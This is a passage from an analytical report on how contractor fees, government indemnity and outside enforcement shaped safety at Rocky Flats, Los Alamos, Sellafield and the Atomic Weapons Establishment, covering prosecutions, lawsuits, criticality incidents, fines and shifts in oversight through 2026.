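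The investigation was limited. The jurors did not try to decide whether the plant had endangered its workers or neighbors. A prosecutor told them that no federal law stopped the department from dumping radioactive material into rivers and reservoirs, so they left such releases out. They also heard mainly from the prosecution, and the accused had no chance to answer the evidence at a trial.

### The guilty plea and Rockwell's defense

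In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty, without a trial, to ten crimes under the hazardous waste and clean water laws, five of them felonies, and agreed to an $18.5 million fine. The fine was one of the largest for an environmental crime up to that time, but it equaled only 69% of the award fees Rockwell had received in fiscal 1986–1988. The jurors had also approved charges against individual employees of the department and its contractors, but the U.S. attorney, Michael Norton, would not sign them.

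A House subcommittee under Representative Howard Wolpe criticized the settlement in January 1993. Prosecutors had said it would be hard to convict individuals for conduct that the department's culture had encouraged. The subcommittee objected that this reasoning excused the people responsible for that culture. The department faced no charge because the grand jury could not indict a federal agency and could only describe it as an unindicted co-conspirator.

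Rockwell said it had acted as its customer directed. In September 1989 it sued the government, arguing that it could not carry out its contract without breaking the waste law, because the plant produced mixed waste that it had nowhere to send. The department replaced Rockwell with EG&G, which took over on January 1, 1990, and soon gave the same explanation for its own violations.

The lack of a disposal site, the department's legal arguments and its refusal to budget enough money all support this defense. The defense is much weaker where Rockwell withheld information from the department. From the mid-1980s the company mixed sludge from its waste ponds with cement to make blocks called pondcrete. By October 1986 it knew that some blocks had not hardened. The department found out only in May 1988, when blocks stored outdoors began to leak.

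A former Rockwell engineer, James Stone, sued the company in July 1989 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share in the proceeds. The government later joined the case, and he and the government argued that Rockwell had made false statements about its environmental performance to obtain award fees. In 1999 a jury found in their favor on the pondcrete claim for April 1987 through September 1988 but rejected the other claims. It set the damages at about $1.4 million, which the law tripled to $4.2 million.

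In 2007 the Supreme Court took away Stone's share. He had predicted that the blocks would fail because of faulty piping, but the jury heard that a foreman had used too little cement after Stone left the company. The government kept its judgment against Rockwell.

This verdict is the most direct evidence that the fee itself caused harm. Rockwell received about $14 million in award fees over those 18 months, assuming it earned its 1987 award evenly through the year. Telling the department about the soft blocks would have put some of that money at risk. An operator with a fixed fee might still have made bad pondcrete but would have had less reason to hide it.

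### Cook v. Rockwell

Neighbors of the plant sued Dow and Rockwell in January 1990 on behalf of the owners of thousands of properties downwind. They claimed that plutonium from the plant was a trespass on the land and interfered with its use. In February 2006, a jury found both companies liable and awarded about $177 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In 2008 the trial judge entered a judgment of $926 million, more than half of it interest that had built up before the judgment.

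The companies appealed, and in 2010 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out the judgment. It held that the Price-Anderson Act applied only if the plutonium had damaged the property or caused a loss of its use, and that plutonium in the soil and the neighbors' fear of it were not enough. The court found that the trial judge had not required the jury to decide whether such damage or loss had occurred.

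The neighbors then argued that they could keep their verdict under Colorado's ordinary nuisance law. In 2015 the Tenth Circuit agreed, in an opinion by Judge Neil Gorsuch. He wrote that Congress had not meant the Price-Anderson Act to wipe out claims over harm that fell short of a nuclear incident. In May 2016 the two sides settled for $375 million. Boeing, which had acquired the Rockwell business responsible for the case, agreed to pay about $244 million and Dow about $131 million.

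The Energy Department approved the settlement and reimbursed Dow and Rockwell under the indemnities in their old contracts, so federal taxpayers rather than the companies paid for contamination that had begun with a fire in 1957.

The settlement can be used to estimate how much deterrence the indemnity removed. Rockwell's share equaled about 27 years of award fees at the 1986–1988 rate, but a payment so far in the future would have mattered less at the time. Discounted at 7% a year, $244 million in 2016 was worth about $37 million in 1988, or four years of award fees. That would have been a serious sum to a manager who expected to pay it. For Dow in 1957, the same calculation reduces $131 million to $2.4 million, before allowing for the good chance that nobody would ever sue.

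### A new operator and a new formula

The department changed its fee rules soon after the raid, including a requirement that at least 51% of an award fee depend on safety, health and the environment. EG&G worked for a fixed fee for its first 15 months at Rocky Flats and then moved to an award fee. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) examined EG&G's first evaluation under the new formula, for April through June 1991.

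A board of department officials scored EG&G in ten areas and gave safety and environmental matters more than half the weight. The board listed 29 significant deficiencies and rated EG&G "marginal" in the area that combined safety, health and quality assurance. Its overall rating was "satisfactory", which would have earned EG&G no award fee. The manager of the department's Rocky Flats office then raised the score by ten points, to "good", and EG&G received $1,733,300.

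The manager did not dispute the board's findings. He said that EG&G had inherited a plant in deplorable condition and deserved credit for progress, and that he would not have expected any contractor to meet the new standards yet. This is a reasonable argument for setting easier targets at the start, but under the evaluation plan, "good" meant no significant deficiencies. The manager also credited EG&G with improving the plant's public image and safety culture, although the board had found its efforts on safety culture insufficient.

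Headquarters reviewed this award under the division of authority that GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) had recommended, with program offices approving fees and other offices advising. The department's safety office objected that the manager's reasons did not support the higher fee, but its role was only advisory. Although the new formula had changed the weight of safety in the score, Defense Programs, the office responsible for weapons production, still had the power to approve the fee and so decide the final score.

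GAO looked at only one three-month period, so the episode does not show how the new system worked over time. Because the manager had also left the scores in the individual areas unchanged, nobody could tell whether safety had accounted for 51% of the final fee.

### Fee, indemnity, secrecy and enforcement

The award fee cannot explain the plant's basic condition. Dow had fires and leaking drums under a fixed fee. EG&G also began on a fixed fee, and according to Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2, little changed in the two and a half years after the raid. Any operator would have struggled with old buildings and waste that had nowhere to go. The fee did more to make Rockwell's reports unreliable, because it rewarded the company for a good report every six months. The pondcrete verdict shows that Rockwell gave false ones. Congress suspected more false reporting, and in *50 USC 2782* it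 ordered the department to investigate whether Rockwell's production bonuses from 1981 to 1988 involved fraud.

The effect of indemnity is harder to isolate because the government indemnified all three operators. It may have made them all less careful, but it can't explain the differences between them. It clearly determined who paid the neighbors. It did not protect Rockwell from prosecution, and fear of prison could have made managers more careful if anyone before 1989 had expected the government to bring charges at its own plant.

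Nobody expected outsiders to investigate Rocky Flats, largely because of secrecy and weak enforcement. The Environmental Protection Agency could not punish another federal agency, and both federal and state regulators preferred to spend their limited resources on easier cases. Evidence of crimes already in the state health department's files prompted the investigation. After agents entered the plant with a warrant, the Department of Energy changed its fee rules within three weeks and replaced the operator within seven months. It also stopped plutonium production there late in 1989 and never resumed it. The indemnity stayed the same throughout, so outside access is a better explanation for the sudden change.

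While negotiating a cleanup agreement with the regulators in 1991, the department still refused to accept automatic fines for continued violations and implied that EG&G would resign if the agreement contained them.

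## Los Alamos and the contract reforms after 1989

Congress kept the nuclear indemnity in 1988 but gave contractors new reasons to be careful. It let the Energy Department fine the companies it indemnifies, and it set up an outside board to examine safety at the weapons plants. At some sites, the department later put much larger fees at risk. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs warheads and makes their plutonium cores, has been through all of these changes. The University of California ran it until 2006, a company with for-profit partners ran it until 2018, and a group of nonprofit organizations runs it now.

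### Fines and advice

The 1988 law added section 234A to the Atomic Energy Act. This section allows the department to impose civil penalties on indemnified contractors, subcontractors and suppliers that break its nuclear safety rules. The regulation 10 CFR Part 820 sets out the procedure. The department investigates, sends the contractor a preliminary notice of violation and considers its reply before making the notice final. It can also send an enforcement letter, which carries no penalty. Another regulation, 10 CFR Part 851, covers ordinary workplace hazards.

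The University of California, which operated Los Alamos, was at first exempt from penalties. According to the Department of Energy, the law excused seven named operators, including the university, and also gave nonprofit educational institutions automatic relief from penalties. In 2005 Congress replaced both exceptions with a cap, so a nonprofit operator now pays no more in penalties than the fees it receives in the contract year of the violation. The cap protects a university's other money, but it also limits fines for an operator with a $5 million fee to $5 million, even if its violation could have contaminated a town.

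The department also no longer paid every fine that other regulators imposed. Under a rule it adopted in 1991, profit-making operators had to pay fines and other avoidable costs that resulted from their own negligence, up to the amount of their fee. The rule did not cover nonprofit operators.

The other addition was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of five experts that Congress created in September 1988. Its legal mission, quoted in Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), is to advise the energy secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" of the plants, so the secretary kept both jobs. The department must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations but need not follow them, as ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can order a commercial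 reactor to shut down.

The Board can do little when the department disagrees, as its work at Savannah River shows. In 2019 the Board recommended better protection for people working near the site's tritium buildings, where an earthquake could start a fire. The department rejected the recommendation. The Board then asked for a yearly report on safety improvements, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

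### A larger fee for the same laboratory

The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, and by the early 2000s its fee was less than $10 million a year. In 2006 the contract went to Los Alamos National Security, a company the university owned with Bechtel, BWXT and URS. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, puts the profit from running Los Alamos at $558.8 million over ten years (*Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture at nuclear weapons*, 2017). That is about $56 million a year, more than five times the university's old fee.

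Some of the laboratory's safety problems predated the new contract. The gravest hazard was a criticality accident, in which too much plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction and releases a deadly burst of radiation. Such accidents killed three people at Los Alamos between 1945 and 1958, while the university ran the laboratory. In 2005 the laboratory's program for preventing them still fell short of many industry standards. Doug Bowen, an engineer on the criticality safety staff, later said, "We couldn't prove we were safe."

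The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) reports that two months into the new contract, the Safety Board concluded that the laboratory needed more than three times as many criticality engineers as the ten it had. The laboratory's director of high-hazard operations replied that the laboratory did not consider an accidental chain reaction credible.

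The department offered the new operator millions of dollars for meeting deadlines in weapons design and production. It offered another bonus for reaching basic criticality standards, which Bowen thought a contractor should meet without extra pay. The operator promised to comply in 2007. That September, members of the Board found much more material in the plutonium vaults than the inventories showed, and the laboratory closed its plutonium building, PF-4, for a month. The laboratory said it had set up a committee to fix the program, but in 2010 department officials could find no record that the committee had ever met. By then the promised date had slipped to 2011.

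### Eight rods and a three-year shutdown

On August 11, 2011, technicians in PF-4 placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them for their managers. They ignored a warning sign and exceeded the workspace's limit by about 25%. A few more rods could have started a chain reaction.

The response was also dangerous. Workers should have left the room, because the water in a human body reflects neutrons and makes a chain reaction more likely. Instead, a supervisor had a technician move the rods apart by hand, and a more senior official let others in the room keep working. Bowen, by then the head of criticality safety, learned of it about 90 minutes after the discovery. He believed managers had delayed the call because they feared news coverage.

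Within about 18 months, 12 of the 14 criticality safety staff had left. Bowen recalled a URS official telling him that the laboratory did not need a criticality program and that URS could make more money by replacing the team with its own employees. The official did not respond to requests for comment, so this account rests on Bowen's word. But independent evidence supports the staff's general complaint. A group of government experts reported in April 2012 that the engineers "had lost trust in their line management".

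In 2013 the laboratory's director stopped work with plutonium in PF-4, in consultation with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons complex. An internal estimate put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day. At that rate, a year-long closure would cost almost $500 million, about nine times the operator's average annual profit.

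NNSA said that all of the operations paused in the shutdown had resumed by late 2016, but the Center for Public Integrity reported in June 2017 that the laboratory still lacked permission to resume work with plutonium liquids. The center also found that Los Alamos had broken criticality rules three times as often in 2016 as the department's 23 other nuclear sites combined. James McConnell, the top safety official at NNSA, told a hearing that month, "They're not where we need them yet."

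### The drum and the $57 million penalty

In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository half a mile underground in southern New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had mixed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, and the mixture heated up inside the drum. The accident exposed 21 people to radiation and closed the repository for almost three years.

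NNSA withheld $57 million from the laboratory's operator, 90% of the performance fee it could have earned that year. The penalty covered less than 4% of the government's costs, which had reached about $1.5 billion by 2017. If the chance of such an accident was 1% a year, removing that risk would have been worth $15 million a year to the government but only $570,000 to an operator that expected to lose $57 million in an accident.

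The Price-Anderson indemnity had little to do with this gap. The government bore most of the cost as owner of the repository, and only a small part could have come from outsiders' claims. The department could have shifted the cost to the contractor only by writing a contract that made the contractor pay for damage to government property.

Losing the contract probably cost the companies more than the 2014 penalty. In 2012 they missed the score needed for an automatic one-year extension, but NNSA waived the requirement in order to support the laboratory's new director. After later accidents, the department decided in 2016 to open the contract to competition. Ernest Moniz, then the energy secretary, said the laboratory's safety lapses had contributed to the decision. Los Alamos National Security left in 2018, after 12 years. GAO has estimated that the department's contracts last 17 years on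 average, including extensions. Five more years at $56 million a year would have brought in $280 million, nearly five times the 2014 penalty.

This threat is weaker in practice because the workers stay and some owners return. The new operator, Triad National Security, belongs to the University of California, Texas A&M and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. The University of California has had a part in all three contracts. Honeywell took over Sandia, another weapons laboratory, in 2017, and a spokesman there said about a dozen new people had come in.

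### The critics' figures and the department's reply

The Center for Public Integrity examined the whole weapons complex and found that, over ten years, the department reduced or waived 19 of the 21 major fines it said the law allowed, cutting the total from $7.3 million to about $4 million. In the same decade, the contractors at eight sites earned more than $2 billion in profit, or 86% of the maximum. The fines equaled about 0.2% of that profit. The Los Alamos contractor earned 78% of its maximum, the lowest share of the eight, while the contractors at Sandia and Kansas City earned 96%.

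The fines are small partly because the department's enforcement office cannot fine a contractor for a violation if the officials who set its fee have already withheld money for it. In 2013 a detonator exploded in a worker's hand at Sandia, moments after he removed it from a block of explosive. NNSA imposed no fine because it had withheld $686,000 of the operator's profit in 2014 for this and other problems. The operator still earned $26.3 million for 2014, 93% of the maximum.

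NNSA also had few people to check what contractors told it. In 2015 Congress limited the agency to 1,690 employees, while its contractors had 42,404, about 25 for each federal employee.

Frank Klotz, who led NNSA, responded to the critics in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Klotz Responds To Center For Public Integrity's Series On Safety Culture*. He said that the agency had withheld more than $82 million from the Los Alamos operator between 2013 and 2016 because of safety and operational problems. He added that the laboratory had hired more criticality staff and that no nuclear site under the department had had a criticality accident in nearly 40 years. McConnell gave reporters a chart showing that NNSA's sites lost fewer workdays to injuries than comparable private industries did. The agency's rate had held fairly steady for six years.

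In the chart, NNSA used private industry's 2015 rate for every year, which it said made the chart easier to read. Industry's rate had been falling, so the chart understated the agency's lead in the earlier years but also hid that the lead was shrinking.

Both sides could be right, because their figures measure different dangers:

| Measure | Finding | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Workdays lost to injury | Steady for six years and lower than in comparable industries | Everyday injuries |
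| Violation notices, enforcement letters and consent orders | 5 in 2013, 16 in 2015 and 12 in 2016 | Both kinds of danger, and how strictly officials enforce the rules |
| Criticality accidents at the department's sites | None in nearly 40 years | Rare disasters, with too few events to measure the risk |
| Breaches of criticality rules in 2016 | Three times as frequent at Los Alamos as at 23 other sites combined | Rare disasters |
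| Qualified criticality engineers at Los Alamos in 2017 | 10 of the 27 needed | Rare disasters |

The number of engineers comes from a Safety Board review that the Las Vegas Review-Journal described.

Falls, burns and back injuries happen often enough that their yearly rate shows how well a laboratory prevents them, but a laboratory with a low rate can still store plutonium unsafely. When Los Alamos technicians placed plutonium rods too close together for a photograph in 2011, nobody was hurt, so no workdays were lost. A record free of criticality accidents (uncontrolled nuclear chain reactions) is also weak evidence of safety, because these accidents are rare even where precautions are poor. Near misses, rule violations and vacant safety posts are better indicators of the risk, although a site that reports its mistakes honestly may look worse than one that hides them.

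### Enforcement under the new operator

Triad's violations are better documented than its improvements. O'Neill's *Triad Hit By DOE With Preliminary Notice Of Violation* (2023) reports that in May 2023 the Department of Energy issued a preliminary notice listing five nuclear safety violations from four events at PF-4 in 2021, all in the second-highest category of severity. The department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Triad National Security, LLC* (2025) announced an inquiry into a series of worker contaminations in the laboratory's plutonium area between August 2023 and June 2025.

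In July 2026 the Department of Energy sent Triad an enforcement letter about an incident in May 2024, when a worker testing small plutonium heaters for spacecraft found radioactive powder on a glove. Triad had classed the heaters' fuel capsules as sealed sources in order to leave them out of the building's plutonium inventory, but had not applied that classification in its program for checking sealed sources, so the capsules were left out of both. Triad took six days to recognize that a leaking capsule might put the building over its legal limit.

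A later analysis found that the capsule had not failed, and Triad's regular leak checks had reduced the danger. But the department thought Triad's study of the causes was incomplete and might not prevent a recurrence. In its letter, the department imposed no penalty and did not ask for a reply.

Two other cases from that summer involved more ordinary hazards. The Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026) describes a worker hurt while moving material with a telehandler, a type of forklift. In August the department opened an investigation into an injury from an electrical arc flash.

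### Did putting more money at risk help?

The larger fee did not solve the criticality safety problem at Los Alamos. The safety program was deficient in 2005, when the university earned little, and the new operator missed its own deadlines for years while earning far more. Neither contract supports a simple rule about how much to pay an operator.

The best argument for the larger fee is that the laboratory added safety staff and restarted most of its plutonium work in the years when NNSA withheld $82 million. But PF-4 was closed in that period, and the operator could not meet its weapons deadlines, or earn the money attached to them, until officials let the facility reopen. The shutdown gave managers a strong reason to hire engineers, so it is impossible to tell from the payments alone how much the fee cuts added to that incentive.

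Evidence from outside Los Alamos gives more reason to doubt that fees change daily conduct. A National Academy of Public Administration panel found in 2013 that award payments were not a major motivator because "all labs get most" of what is available. In a 2010 internal paper, a Sandia official dismissed the belief that contractors work harder when their fee is at risk, writing that "we just don't operate that way". Sandia's managers were then seeking a higher fixed fee in place of performance pay, so they had a reason to play down the effect.

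Tying the fee to deadlines may have done some harm. Bowen said that people in operations pushed the limits when they were trying to finish something. Department investigators described similar pressure at Sandia but did not trace it to the fee. In August 2011, three days before an experiment with molten lithium was due to end there, an explosion lifted the roof of the building and knocked a worker to the floor. The investigators concluded that the work was far enough behind schedule "to encourage short cuts". Don Nichols, a former head of safety at NNSA, thought that managers mainly felt the urgency of national security, which a smaller bonus would not remove.

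On this evidence, putting a larger fee at risk did not clearly improve safety. Stopping work had a more visible effect, but it required officials willing to accept a delay to the weapons program.

### Faster production and weaker oversight since 2025

NNSA has since made production its priority. Williams (2026), who heads the agency, told Congress in April that it would focus on "delivering real capabilities, at speed". Under Project Velocity, the Energy Department is reviewing about 80 internal orders to speed up weapons work, according to the ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). Wilden (2026), in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*, describes Project Velocity as one of the department's most ambitious deregulation efforts in decades.

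In 2011 the laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, asked to be freed from the department's safety oversight, arguing that nobody had shown that enforcement made workers safer. The Obama administration dropped 38 of the department's 80 safety directives. GAO found in 2012 that the department could not show that the change had improved safety or productivity.

The Safety Board is less able to examine the new changes. It lost its quorum of three when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in early 2025, and since October 2025 it has had only one member, Patricia Lee. The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without a quorum the Board could offer only nonbinding advice. The Board could never order the department to act, and now it also cannot issue the formal recommendations that the department had to answer.

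The Board has also lost access to information. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no refusals of information for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight and told Congress that its problems with access were the worst in its history. The Department of Energy excluded the Board's staff from a regular call about safety across the weapons sites. It also withheld the technical reviews for two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, and did not deliver the annual report on criticality safety that was due in January.

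One suspended review concerned the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear explosives. A stray current from a tester could be dangerous. NNSA paused its cooperation in March while it considered whether the subject fell within the Board's jurisdiction.

Department officials defended the refusals by saying that some of the material was preliminary or concerned buildings outside the Board's authority, and some argued that a board without a quorum could not demand answers. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that the law entitles it to whatever access it considers necessary, except for people who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties. The department had also tried to limit access in 2018, and Congress later directed the two sides to agree on terms. They signed an agreement in 2022,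 and the Board says the new restrictions contradict it.

The Board also asked for a memo about removing the basic principle of keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" from the department's radiation rules. The memo was due by January 6, 2026, and the department had still not provided it in late April. Without the principle, a contractor that kept its workers just under the legal limit would have no duty to reduce their exposure further. The health effects could take decades to appear, long after the contractor had collected its fee.

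State regulators can still issue orders on hazardous waste. In February 2026 the New Mexico Environment Department (2026) imposed a $6 million penalty on the Energy Department for violations at Los Alamos, including its handling of chromium-contaminated groundwater. On December 4 the state ordered the Energy Department to remove 2,600 drums of radioactive waste from the laboratory by the end of 2031, and it moved to revoke the waste repository's permit. Federal officials have said the drums are protected. A contractor at the laboratory reported a record 89 waste shipments in the latest fiscal year. According to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026), disobeying the removal order could bring a fine of $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a full year.

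## British nuclear sites under private operators

Britain put private companies in charge of two of its most hazardous nuclear sites and later took both back. A consortium ran Sellafield, a complex of old reactors, fuel plants and waste stores in northwest England, from 2008 to 2016. Other companies ran the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's nuclear warheads, from 1993 to 2021. An independent regulator could license and prosecute the operators of the British sites, whereas American weapons plants answered for nuclear safety to the department that owned them, and the only outside body was an advisory board. Comparing the two systems helps to show how much outside enforcement matters.

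### The Sellafield contract

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, has owned Sellafield since 2005. Sellafield Limited runs the site and holds the nuclear license. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing risk reduction at Sellafield* (2012), the Authority transferred the shares in that company in November 2008 to Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of URS, AMEC and AREVA, for up to 17 years. The consortium chose the top executives and lent the company specialists. About 9,200 workers stayed with the company, and the Authority avoided the slow process of licensing a new operator.

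The site had been poorly run under public ownership before the consortium took over. The previous parent company, British Nuclear Group, belonged to the government, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Thirty-Eighth Report*. For decades, successive operators had given little thought to how to remove the waste. The worst hazards were four decaying ponds and silos full of old fuel and radioactive debris. Nuclear Management Partners told Parliament that it could not inspect the site before the takeover, and that its first review found more than 4,700 problems or gaps.

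The Authority reimbursed Sellafield Limited's allowable costs, which came to £1.6 billion in 2011–12. It also paid about £54 million in fees that year, which the company could pass to the consortium as dividends.

### An indemnity without a limit

British law makes the operator of a nuclear site liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, but at the time capped that liability at £140 million. Victims could claim only from the operator, not its suppliers. These rules rest on international conventions that the United States had not joined, so a foreign victim might have sued a member of the consortium in an American court, where the cap would not apply. Energy minister Mike O'Brien said in a debate reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Industry Finance Debate* (2008) that no insurer would cover this risk. The government therefore agreed to bear it.

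Hencke (2008), in *MP's anger as state bears cost of any Sellafield disaster*, reported that the taxpayers' liability was unlimited and extended to accidents that were the consortium's fault. This is compatible with O'Brien's account, because the indemnity was for an unusual kind of claim but covered such claims without limit and regardless of fault. The American Price-Anderson indemnity covers a much wider range of claims, up to a cap.

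The consortium told ministers that it would withdraw without the indemnity, according to The Independent's *IoS Investigation*. Ministers said they could not meaningfully value the indemnity because a claim was so unlikely. Paul Flynn, a Labour member of Parliament, replied that they could not value it because the possible loss was so large. He cited an estimate that Sellafield held 2,400 kilograms of caesium-137, compared with the 27 kilograms released at Chernobyl. An estimate of the indemnity's cost was still possible in either case. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a £50 billion claim would cost an average of £500,000 a year.

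Parliament had little chance to discuss any of this. The government normally gives members 14 sitting days to object to a new liability of more than £250,000. As Flynn (2008) pointed out in a motion, the government had followed that procedure a few months earlier for a waste repository near Drigg. For Sellafield, the previous energy minister, Malcolm Wicks, wrote to the chairs of two committees on July 14. The document did not reach the House of Commons Library until October 15, 75 days after the deadline for objections and nine days after the government had concluded the contract.

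O'Brien blamed a junior official's mistake and denied a cover-up. But the secretary of state had also argued that writing to the committee chairs was an acceptable alternative to notifying the whole House. The chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, who had not objected in July, now disagreed and thought the period for objections should reopen. The takeover went ahead on November 24. In the United States, by contrast, Congress repeatedly debated and voted on the contractors' indemnity.

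### Fees for saving money

The fee at Rocky Flats had favored production, but much of the fee at Sellafield depended on doing the same work for less than a baseline estimate. According to the National Audit Office's *Assurance of reported savings at Sellafield* (2013), the efficiency fee could be as much as 17.5% of savings up to a tenth of the eligible budget, and 25% of savings beyond that. With an eligible budget of £1 billion and savings of £150 million, the maximum fee would have been £30 million. Sellafield Limited also had to reach certain milestones to collect the money.

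During 2012–13 the Authority removed the ponds and silos from the efficiency fee because it wanted progress there more than savings. The National Audit Office warned that the company could look more efficient by charging other costs to the ponds and silos. The Authority said it would keep monitoring the total cost of the whole site.

Performance did not improve quickly. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015), three of the four pond and silo programs were further behind schedule in March 2014 than a year earlier. At one of them, the pile fuel cladding silo, the work completed was worth 65% of what had been planned by then, down from 73%. One year is a short test for projects that last decades, but the results don't suggest that the fee was the main obstacle.

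The change also made it easier for the consortium to keep its contract. The Authority had to extend the contract if the company met a set of minimum standards, including one for savings over the first five years:

| How the parties calculated the standard | Target | Forecast in late 2013 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, as in the original contract | £796 million | £652 million | Missed |
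| Ponds and silos left out from December 2012, the Authority's view | £699 million | £691 million | Narrowly missed |
| Ponds and silos left out from April 2012, the consortium's view | £612 million | £665 million | Met |

The Authority announced an extension in October 2013, calling this the best option available. It later accepted that savings had reached £715 million. Over the first term, it paid Sellafield Limited £237 million in fees.

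### Overruns at public expense

The consortium risked only part of its fee when projects went wrong. Evaporator D, a plant to concentrate liquid waste from fuel reprocessing, was expected to cost £397 million when construction began in 2009. By 2012 the estimate was £641 million. Taxpayers bore the whole £244 million increase, while the overrun could reduce the consortium's available fees by up to £40 million, about a sixth of that amount.

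One cause was an earthquake design that far exceeded the standards. Reimbursement had let DuPont buy spare capacity at Hanford that proved valuable, but at Sellafield it paid for unnecessary precautions. The consortium was not solely to blame, since others had placed the main contracts before it arrived and the Authority had let construction start before the design was settled.

A fixed price worked better for a new waste store. The cost to the public rose by £9 million, and the National Audit Office estimated that it could have been some £40 million higher under cost reimbursement. But a builder could estimate the store's price because it resembled two already on the site, whereas nobody could estimate the price of emptying a silo whose contents were partly unknown.

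The estimated cost of one plant to treat waste from the silos quadrupled from £668 million in May 2011 to £2.7 billion in December 2014. The project was the third attempt to build the plant. Before the consortium arrived, the site's operators had spent about £528 million on the first two attempts and then found that the designs could not treat the waste safely. Pressure to show progress had sometimes led Sellafield Limited to start building too early, under both public and private owners.

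Stopping work at the weapons plants usually made people safer, but delay at Sellafield prolongs the danger because the waste stays in old buildings that continue to decay. Nuclear Management Partners reported the site's best industrial safety performance ever and the first removal of spent fuel from an old pond in 50 years. Removing the fuel directly reduced the main hazard, while the safety record, like the injury figures for the American sites, mostly concerns everyday accidents.

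### Why the Sellafield contract ended

The Authority began a review in March 2014 and decided in January 2015 to take the company back. The official reason, given in energy secretary Edward Davey's written statement *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*, was that Sellafield was too complex and uncertain for a private owner to take responsibility for the whole site. Davey also told the House of Commons that the consortium's performance had improved and was not the reason for the decision (Parallel Parliament, 2015). He said the same model worked at Dounreay, a former reactor site in Scotland, because the Authority could specify the work there.

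Members of Parliament who had followed the contract were more critical. In *Progress on the Sellafield site*, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee said the Authority had taken far too long to deal with "management incompetence". The accounting firm KPMG had also found that the consortium's aims did not match the Authority's duty to get value for money, and that the consortium's member companies had potential conflicts of interest when they worked as subcontractors. The consortium replied that such work, excluding staff on loan, made up about 3% of spending on suppliers, and that its people had no influence over the award of subcontracts.

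Later events weakened Davey's distinction between Sellafield and simpler sites. The National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2018) refers to the Authority's "failed procurement and management" of a contract to clean up 12 other sites. The National Audit Office's *Progress report* (2020) records that the Authority ended that contract early as well.

Cost and control drove the decision. Safety was one aim of the review, but ministers did not cite an accident or a violation. The Authority expected public ownership to reduce payments to the private partner, bring the managers' aims closer to its own and keep leaders in place for longer. Sellafield had had four managing directors in five years, although two left because of illness. Leaving the contract cost about £430,000, less than 1% of a year's fees, so the Authority could have acted sooner without a large penalty.

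### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Ministry of Defence adopted the government-owned, contractor-operated model for AWE in 1993, with Hunting-BRAE as the first operator. In 1999 the ministry gave a 25-year contract to AWE Management Limited. By 2020 Lockheed Martin owned 51% of that company, with Serco and Jacobs Engineering as partners, according to Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology* (2020).

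The Ministry of Defence began looking for alternatives in July 2019, about five years before the contract was due to end. Its *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement* (2020) says that public ownership would remove the "current commercial arrangements" and make it easier to manage the nuclear deterrent and invest in staff and buildings, and also mentions value for money. The ministry took ownership of AWE on July 1, 2021.

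Control was the main stated reason for the change. A government answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament linked the change to the program for a replacement warhead. The ministry thanked the departing companies and did not mention safety failures, but a government that ends a contract on good terms has little reason to publish complaints. The ministry also withheld further information about the new warhead, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether public ownership has sped up the work.

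Ownership also brought the ministry new obligations. In July 2022 it guaranteed AWE's pension scheme, according to the UK Parliament's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Pension Scheme* (2022).

Sellafield Limited and AWE plc remained separate companies after their private owners left, rather than becoming arsenals staffed by civil servants. The two cases therefore show more about the effect of a fee-earning owner than about government employment.

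### Who held the license and who could prosecute

At Sellafield, only the license holder, Sellafield Limited, could make operational decisions, not the Authority or the consortium. The Office for Nuclear Regulation could order the company to finish or stop work by a certain date, and the Environment Agency controlled its radioactive discharges. AWE's sites came under the same licensing law in 1997, four years after the first private operator arrived, and AWE plc became the license holder.

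The regulators could also take these companies to court. British Nuclear Group, which the government owned, went on trial in 2006 over an accident at Thorp, Sellafield's reprocessing plant. Courts fined AWE plc, then under private management, £200,000 in 2013 over a fire in an explosives building and £1 million in 2018 over an electrical safety failure. Britain gave the license to a company, which prosecutors could charge whether its shareholders were public or private. This avoided the immunity that had protected the Energy Department at Rocky Flats.

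Licensing is less effective when the danger comes from delay. In 2000 the nuclear regulator set binding deadlines for treating Sellafield's hazardous waste. The site's 2011 plan set later dates, which the regulators acknowledged were more realistic. They could order a dangerous operation to stop, but they could not make the site empty a silo before anyone had built a working machine for the job.

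### Sellafield under public ownership

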